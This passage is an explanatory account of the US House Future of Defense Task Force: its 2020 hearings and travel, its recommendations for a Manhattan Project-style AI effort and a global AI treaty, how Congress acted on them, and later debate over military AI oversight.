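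The most specific discussion of AI in combat began with Mitchell's concern that future forces would depend on networks an enemy would try to jam. He had asked about this in several settings, including classified briefings, and received what he considered a "pretty vague and lame answer". Brose proposed that AI sort information where troops collect it and send on only what matters. He said the military was looking for needles in haystacks by shipping all the hay to one place. Moulton saw a conflict with the first hearing, where Flournoy had praised a big new Air Force network for managing battles. The witnesses thought the two approaches could coexist. Fanning thought forces still need the wider picture from headquarters when the network works, and have to be able to fight on when it fails.

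DesJarlais asked who the witnesses meant when they kept saying that "we" should make big bets. Fanning described a joint effort by Congress, industry and universities. "But somebody has got to make the call," DesJarlais said. Shah then named the Pentagon's program executive offices, which run the major weapons programs, and added that the people in them had little reason to take a risk on a new company. His answer suggests why more money for an innovation office might not change what the big programs buy.

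Again, nobody named a program to cut. When Slotkin asked Fanning what should go, he talked about the process instead, saying that industry should take part in the decision alongside Congress and the Pentagon. Davis submitted written questions to all three witnesses, including whether the Pentagon should worry less about how it buys and more about what it buys, but the printed transcript, published in 2022, contains no answers to them.

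### Five trips

| Trip | Dates | Travelers on record | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax International Security Forum, Canada | 22–24 November 2019 | None named | None given |
| Vietnam, Cambodia and Thailand | 17–24 January 2020 | Moulton, Banks, two committee staff; Ron Estes | About $58,700, without Estes |
| Munich Security Conference, Germany | 14–15 February 2020 | Moulton, one committee staff member | $32,840, together with Africa |
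| US Africa Command, Djibouti and Kenya | 16–20 February 2020 | The same two | As above |
| Silicon Valley and Boston | 17–21 February 2020 | None named | None given |

The dates come from the task force's final report, and the costs and most of the names come from the travel accounts in the Congressional Record (2020). Laura Rauch went on both trips with recorded costs, and Eric Snelgrove joined her in Asia. The two trips cost about $91,600, nearly all of it for airfare. That was half of what the committee reported for foreign travel in the first quarter of 2020.

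The Asian trip began two days after the renewal. Estes, a Kansas Republican who was not on the Armed Services Committee, joined the co-chairs in Cambodia. *US Congressmen Express Concern over Human Rights and Democracy in Cambodia* (Torn, 2020) reported that the three met the foreign and defense ministers in Phnom Penh on 22 January and raised concerns about democracy, human rights and the country's sovereignty.

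At the February hearing, the co-chairs drew lessons about technology from a week's travel. Moulton said they had seen the "overwhelming influence" of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and that Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba had gained on their American competitors. Banks said he had often heard that people wanted Western alternatives to Chinese products. Neither named his sources, so these are impressions, but if Banks was right, the United States was losing some customers because it had no alternative to sell them.

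Slotkin was also in Germany in mid-February, but with a separate delegation led by Senator Lindsey Graham. Moulton spent most of the week of the Silicon Valley and Boston trip in Djibouti and Kenya, so he could have joined the trip only at the end. It included stops in Palo Alto, Mountain View and Cambridge and was probably the most relevant to AI, but the committee did not publish whom the travelers met or what they learned.

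### What the pandemic cancelled

The task force had planned a third hearing, "Battlefield Perspectives", for March 2020, but the committee postponed and then cancelled it because of COVID-19 restrictions. The committee named no witnesses, but the title suggests people with recent experience of combat or command. All five witnesses at the first two hearings were civilians outside government, so no serving officer testified publicly to the task force about what the forces needed.

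Travel restrictions also prevented a planned visit to NATO headquarters and several Arctic states. Talent and Mitchell had both brought up the Arctic at the first hearing. Talent thought a few more icebreakers would be a cheap way to compete there with Russia and China. Mitchell, a Republican, regretted that President Trump had called off a meeting in Copenhagen with Arctic investment on the agenda.

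The committee's activity report also mentions virtual roundtables. It gives no dates for them, but they most likely took place in the task force's last weeks. The task force expired on 15 April. It had used its only renewal, so Smith and Thornberry could not extend it to make up for the lost month.

### The choice of witnesses

Three of the five public witnesses, Talent, Shah and Brose, had served with Banks on the Reagan Institute task force, as Banks said when he welcomed them. Talent, who had co-chaired that group with former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, previewed its conclusions at the first hearing. Moulton and Banks thanked Work, among others, in their final report. The House task force was therefore partly hearing the findings of an earlier inquiry in which one of its own leaders had taken part.

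Four of the five also worked in or for the industry. Brose urged the government to buy more AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which Anduril sells. He cited defense against drones as an example of a field where the Pentagon had fallen behind, and acknowledged that it was close to his current work. Shah ran a technology company, Fanning represented the manufacturers, and Flournoy advised companies that wanted national security business.

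The task force still had good reason to hear them, because it wanted to know why technology companies avoid the Pentagon, and people who have worked on both sides are best placed to explain it. Their interests also differed. Fanning wanted manufacturers to have a say in what the Pentagon gives up, while Brose wanted contests that some of those manufacturers would lose. They agreed that prototypes too often lead to nothing, and Flournoy and Talent had said much the same in October. That agreement is fairly good evidence that the problem was real, but weaker evidence for the remedy, since most of them would have benefited if the government had bought more new technology.

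The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an association of technologists, investors and former officials, later endorsed the final report and surveyed its members about it at Banks's request, according to the group's *SVDG Reaction*.

Moulton had promised at the first hearing to seek knowledge from "unlikely sources" as well as established experts, but the published lists contain few unlikely sources. Judging by their affiliations, none of the 29 witnesses and briefers came from a human rights or arms control organization, a government spending watchdog, an allied government, the Army or one of the largest weapons makers, although Fanning's association represented those companies. No one on the lists was there as a specialist in AI safety or ethics, and none appeared to doubt that the United States was in a technological race with China. The members may have met such people on their trips, but the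 committee did not publish the names of those they met there. The task force would recommend a global AI treaty, and the person on the lists closest to being an expert on that subject was Woolf, whose field was nuclear weapons.

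## The report of September 2020 and what followed

The task force expired in April 2020, but its members and staff kept working on the report through the summer. They submitted it to Smith and Thornberry on 23 September under the names of all eight members. The co-chairs released it on 29 September and discussed it the next day at an online event, according to Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020).

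The footnotes in the final report of the Future of Defense Task Force show how late the drafting ran. They cite a paper that Michèle Flournoy co-wrote in July, three Congressional Research Service reports from the last week of August, and the Pentagon's annual assessment of the Chinese military, dated 1 September. The pandemic also shaped the argument. The members cited dependence on Chinese medicines as a reason to manufacture at home, and expected the cost of COVID-19 to squeeze defense budgets. Some of this pandemic material could have been in a draft by April.

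The members called their report a white paper that was "neither exhaustive nor conclusive". This was a fair description, since the group had no power over legislation and no longer formally existed.

### Findings and recommendations

The first of the report's 11 findings identify China as the largest threat over the next 20 to 30 years and Russia as the most immediate one. The task force also found that the American military lead had narrowed sharply and that the Pentagon must put new technology ahead of keeping old systems. It considered the Pentagon's new ideas about how to fight promising but not yet workable. It found that AI and biotechnology will matter more than other technologies, and that losing the race in them to China would carry economic, political and ethical risks for decades. The remaining findings concern alliances, cooperation with private companies, rules for new technology,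 and diplomacy, which the members wanted to lead national security policy.

The 14 recommendations cover even more ground.

| No. | Subject | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I | Adopting AI | A national effort modeled on the Manhattan Project |
| II | Rules for AI | A global treaty |
| III | Supply chains | Reliable suppliers, more manufacturing at home, stricter review of foreign investment |
| IV | Legacy platforms | Outside studies, then a panel to advise on what to retire |
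| V | Cyber defense | More shared information and enforceable standards for contractors |
| VI | National service | Larger voluntary programs |
| VII | Research | At least 1 percent of GDP for basic government-supported research and development |
| VIII | Private innovation | Ten times the money for offices that bring new companies' technology to the military |
| IX | Alliances | Stronger old partnerships, new ones, and an extension of the New START nuclear treaty with Russia |
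| X | Technical talent | Better science education, special visas, faster security clearances |
| XI | Ways of fighting | More wargames and exercises, and planning 10 to 30 years ahead |
| XII | Use of force | A new authorization to replace the one from 2001 |
| XIII | Acquisition | Faster buying and more tolerance of risk |
| XIV | National security structure | A much larger State Department in the lead |

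The Armed Services Committee could not act on many of the report's recommendations, even those it agreed with, because other committees deal with schools, immigration and the State Department.

### The Manhattan Project and the treaty

In recommendation I, the members wanted the United States to win the AI race by leading in both the invention and the use of AI, while setting standards for public and private use. They gave the Pentagon credit for spending more and for creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but thought that "cultural resistance" remained. They proposed three measures:

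- Every Major Defense Acquisition Program, meaning a purchase large enough to fall under the Pentagon's strictest statutory review, would have to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funds.
- Every new program of this size would have to be "AI-ready" and fit into the networks that are supposed to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.
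- The Pentagon would get more authority and ability to evaluate technologies that are nearly ready for use, in order to reduce risk, lower costs and get equipment to the forces sooner.

In Recommendation II, the task force called on the United States to lead in writing and ratifying a global treaty on civilian and military AI, citing the country's commitment to human rights. Democracies would lead the drafting. The treaty would establish accountability, promote collaboration and transparency, ensure fairness and limit harmful uses. It would also contain an international code of ethics and privacy protections, and allow amendments as technology advanced. The task force wanted every country to sign, especially those developing and using AI.

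The Manhattan Project is an odd model for the three measures in recommendation I. They would change how the Pentagon buys things, but they set no budget for AI research and create no organization to run it. At the October 2020 Hudson Institute event, transcribed by Clark and Patt, Bryan Clark pointed out that the members seemed to treat AI as mature enough to buy, while the Manhattan Project had to produce something new. Moulton replied that physicists already understood nuclear technology in the 1940s and had to learn how to use it before the Germans did. He also said that just adapting existing AI to existing military uses would be "going backwards". That was a reasonable defense of a big research effort, but the task force had not described one. Moulton had said at Brookings that the recommendation was "literally to have a Manhattan Project-scale effort", but the final report does not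 estimate what it would cost.

Banks thought the first measure might be the most significant in the report. Like Moulton, he thought the Pentagon was ignoring powers it already had, and he called acquisition the one place where Congress could force a change. He may be right, though a program office could evaluate an autonomous aircraft, reject it and still satisfy the rule. At Hudson, Dan Patt said that big programs usually start from an old concept and try to improve its performance, so he struggled to see how new concepts would get in. Banks conceded that the requirement was "just the start".

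The recommendations for an AI race and a treaty are consistent if, as Moulton argued, the leader should write the rules. He said that many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb later worked to keep anyone from using it, a point he credited to former defense secretary Ash Carter. The United States likewise had to lead on AI treaties, he argued, so that China would not set the terms. The nuclear example is not very encouraging, however, because countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, long after the American monopoly had ended and after China had its own bomb.

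The members also left the content of the treaty vague. They named three models: the Geneva Conventions, which protect people in war; the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits who may have nuclear weapons. They did not choose among these very different agreements or explain how anyone would check compliance. They also did not decide whether the treaty should restrict lethal autonomous weapons. They noted that about 25 countries wanted a ban and that the United States opposed one, while Recommendation I, if adopted, would have pushed every major program to consider autonomy.

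### Where the recommendations came from

The tenfold budget increase in recommendation VIII is the easiest to trace to its source. In its chapter on acquisition, the Future of Defense Task Force named Raj Shah as the witness who suggested it. The members changed his list of offices, which had included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and named the Defense Innovation Unit, the Air Force's AFWERX program and Army Futures Command, "and others". Army Futures Command is a major Army command, so multiplying its budget by ten would cost far more than doing so for a small outreach office. The members gave no total for the increase.

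Banks said at Hudson that he had been skeptical of the innovation offices until he visited the Defense Innovation Unit in Boston and Silicon Valley. The co-chairs also visited Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit in Massachusetts. Moulton said its young coders had built a better supply system for the F-35 fighter than the main contractor had, and had built it faster. Recommendation XIII was that the Pentagon use the Kessel Run model.

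For recommendation IV, on legacy platforms, the members cited Flournoy's testimony and repeated her question of whether the money for one aircraft carrier might achieve more if spent on drones, refueling, electronic warfare and long-range weapons. Flournoy had wanted the defense secretary to look for the point of diminishing returns in each program, but the task force wanted RAND or a similar body, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study all the services. A panel from Congress, the Pentagon and industry would follow. Eric Fanning had told Slotkin that these three groups should make the decision together, and the members did not credit him, though their proposal closely resembles his.

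In Recommendation XIII, the task force asks the Pentagon to accept "a less-than-perfect success rate". This resembles Jim Talent's advice to tolerate failure, though the chapter on acquisition cites Chris Brose and Shah on risk, not Talent. Banks gave better evidence of a link to Talent at Hudson, where he recalled Talent and Flournoy as witnesses who had called for a less risk-averse Pentagon.

Some of the witnesses' influence came through their publications. The members' estimate that 70 percent of the military's systems would still be legacy systems in 2030 came from Flournoy's July paper, published almost nine months after her testimony. The members also drew on Brose's book *The Kill Chain* and the Reagan Institute study that Talent had co-chaired.

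The sources of the AI recommendations are harder to trace. The chapters of evidence describe AI's military importance, mostly from published government sources, but don't argue for making every major program evaluate an AI alternative. Their only sentence on the proposed treaty, that advances in AI "will likely require a global compact", has no footnote and is more cautious than the recommendation. Neither hearing contains an obvious source for the treaty. The closest discussion was about the Pentagon's own AI principles, which don't bind anyone else. Moulton is the most likely source, because he had called for American leadership on rules for autonomous weapons in February 2019, but someone could also have suggested a treaty in a closed briefing.

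### Reception

*Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020), a New York Times article preserved by the office of Rep. Seth Moulton, covered the report's release. It described the report as one of many such efforts in Congress, most of which reach a similar conclusion, after which defenders of each old weapon step in to save it. The article also pointed out that this task force had not identified any systems to retire.

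The Times also had doubts about the treaty, because governments largely controlled nuclear and chemical weapons, whereas criminals, terrorists and teenagers could use AI techniques. This is a good objection to copying older arms control treaties wholesale, though a treaty could still restrain armies. The newspaper found it surprising that four Republicans had endorsed global codes of ethics, given the Trump administration's resistance to such agreements. Banks avoided criticizing the White House and praised Carter, who had served under Obama, for bringing private technology into the Pentagon.

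Co-chair Moulton said at Hudson that the findings were "not entirely revolutionary", and his fellow co-chair, Banks, agreed that nothing was necessarily groundbreaking. They thought it mattered more that both parties said the country was already losing. In the trade press, GovCIO Media's *Defense Task Force Final Report Underscores Investment in AI* judged that the members had emphasized AI above everything else.

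When Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings asked about Congress's habit of protecting obsolete bases and weapons, Moulton said he hoped the report would frighten his colleagues into acting. Banks did not know whether it would change attitudes, but he had hopes for newer members. A month later Banks said more bluntly of retiring old weapons, "if you leave this decision up to Congress, it will never happen." Moulton said this was why the task force had recommended that Congress not do it alone. But the panel it proposed included Congress, which would have to vote on the budget in any case.

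Both men were proud that the eight members had agreed on recommendation IV without debate, although all of them represented districts with defense interests. This version was probably the easiest to agree on because it required nobody to give up a particular ship or aircraft.

### What Congress enacted

The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto (Kapp, Mendez and Torreon, *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House had passed its version in July 2020, two months before the task force reported. The bill text summarized by the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities already included a section on joint AI research and development (*H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*). Members may have carried ideas into the bill while still drafting the report, but the act's AI provisions are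 not evidence that they did.

The fullest account of what followed is an implementation report by the Future of Defense Task Force (2022), which the co-chairs sent on 15 March 2022 to Smith and Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican who had succeeded Thornberry as ranking member. They counted 55 specific proposals and judged that 14 were fully or nearly in place, 34 were partly in place or under way, and 7 had made no progress. Proposals on national service had advanced the least.

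These scores measure whether policy moved in the recommended direction, and most do not show that the task force caused the change. The co-chairs cited the provisions below, among others.

| Provision | What it does | Connection to the task force |
|---|---|---|
| FY2022, section 146 | Requires a Pentagon review of major weapons against future threats | The co-chairs credit task force members |
| FY2022, section 1004 | Creates a commission on reforming the defense budget process | Moulton proposed a similar commission |
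| FY2022, section 246 | Requires a report on autonomy in major weapon systems | Resembles recommendation I |
| FY2022, section 836 | Brings software specialists into acquisition | Resembles recommendation I |
| FY2022, section 909 | Creates an officer to recruit digital talent | Resembles recommendation V |
| FY2021, section 219 | Helps the Pentagon work with universities and private groups | Resembles recommendation VIII |
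| FY2021, section 1752 | Creates a national cyber director | Resembles recommendation V; another commission had proposed it |

Section 146 is the easiest provision to credit to the task force, because the co-chairs wrote that its members had "successfully commissioned" the review. They rated recommendation IV nearly complete because of it. That rating was generous, since they had asked for outside studies and then a panel to identify which weapons to retire, while Congress ordered the Pentagon to review its own weapons and the GAO to check the result. The co-chairs' rating also didn't account for the missing panel. They did warn that the review would matter only if the Pentagon then retired old systems and Congress allowed it.

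A list published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) includes Moulton's amendment for a "Defense Resource Budgeting and Allocation Commission", and the final act contained a budget commission under another name. Such a commission was not among the 14 recommendations, so it looks more like a later idea of Moulton's on the same theme. The post of national cyber director came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a separate inquiry that had proposed it in March 2020.

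Funding mostly fell well short of the targets. The Future of Defense Task Force reported that Congress authorized $31.8 million for the Defense Innovation Unit in fiscal year 2022, up from $26.1 million the year before, a 22 percent increase against a recommended 900 percent. (Moulton's figure of $41 million at the February 2020 hearing probably covered other budget lines too.) AFWERX received less than in 2020. Science and technology rose from 2.1 to 2.23 percent of the defense budget, against a target of 3.4 percent. DARPA did better, rising from about $3.5 billion to $4.56 billion.

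In 2021 Slotkin and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican on the committee, led a separate task force on defense supply chains, which published its final report that July. Its path into law is easier to follow. In September Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, offered an amendment requiring a plan to rely less on supplies from areas controlled by foreign adversaries. The committee's amendment list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) labels it an "Initiative of the Critical Supply Chain Task Force". The subject overlapped with recommendation III of the Future of Defense Task Force, but that group's co-chairs cited the 2021 report as separate work.

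### The AI recommendations since 2022

The co-chairs judged that neither AI recommendation had made much progress by March 2022. They rated the requirement to evaluate an AI alternative as "starting", citing section 246. That section calls for a report on autonomy but does not require any program to consider it. They found no proposal in Congress to make new programs AI-ready. They rated the third measure, on evaluating nearly finished technology, as partly in place because of the software specialists, but still thought the Pentagon's buying process was too slow.

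They also rated the treaty as "starting", on thin evidence. None of the three items they cited was an American effort to negotiate a treaty. The first, the Pentagon's AI principles, dated from February 2020, before the task force had reported. The second, the European Union's regulation, which they described as binding, was still a proposal. The third was a set of AI ethics standards that 193 countries had adopted through UNESCO, the United Nations cultural and scientific agency. The standards were not binding, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

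There is still no treaty as broad as the task force wanted. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports that in November 2026 James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for "permanent, serious" talks with China on AI. He argued that Beijing does not want rogue AI agents in its systems any more than Washington does. That shared concern is a more promising basis for an agreement than democratic values, because it gives China its own reason to take part. But if the two countries do not yet hold regular talks, a treaty is probably a long way off.

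In 2020 the task force worried mainly that the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly. The debate in Washington has since moved toward controlling military AI systems already in use. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The same month, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to add safeguards to the still-pending NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

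### The members after the task force

Most of the people behind the report have since left the House. Davis, Mitchell and Thornberry left in January 2021, and Mitchell died that August. Banks and Slotkin won Senate seats in 2024. Waltz resigned from the House in January 2025 to become President Trump's national security adviser and later became ambassador to the United Nations. Houlahan and DesJarlais won re-election to the House in 2024.

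Moulton gave up his House seat to run for the Senate and lost the Democratic primary to Ed Markey in September 2026 (Touchberry, 2026, *Ed Markey survives Massachusetts Senate primary against Seth Moulton*). He is due to leave Congress in January 2027. Smith has been the committee's ranking member since 2023. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), which could make Smith chairman again.
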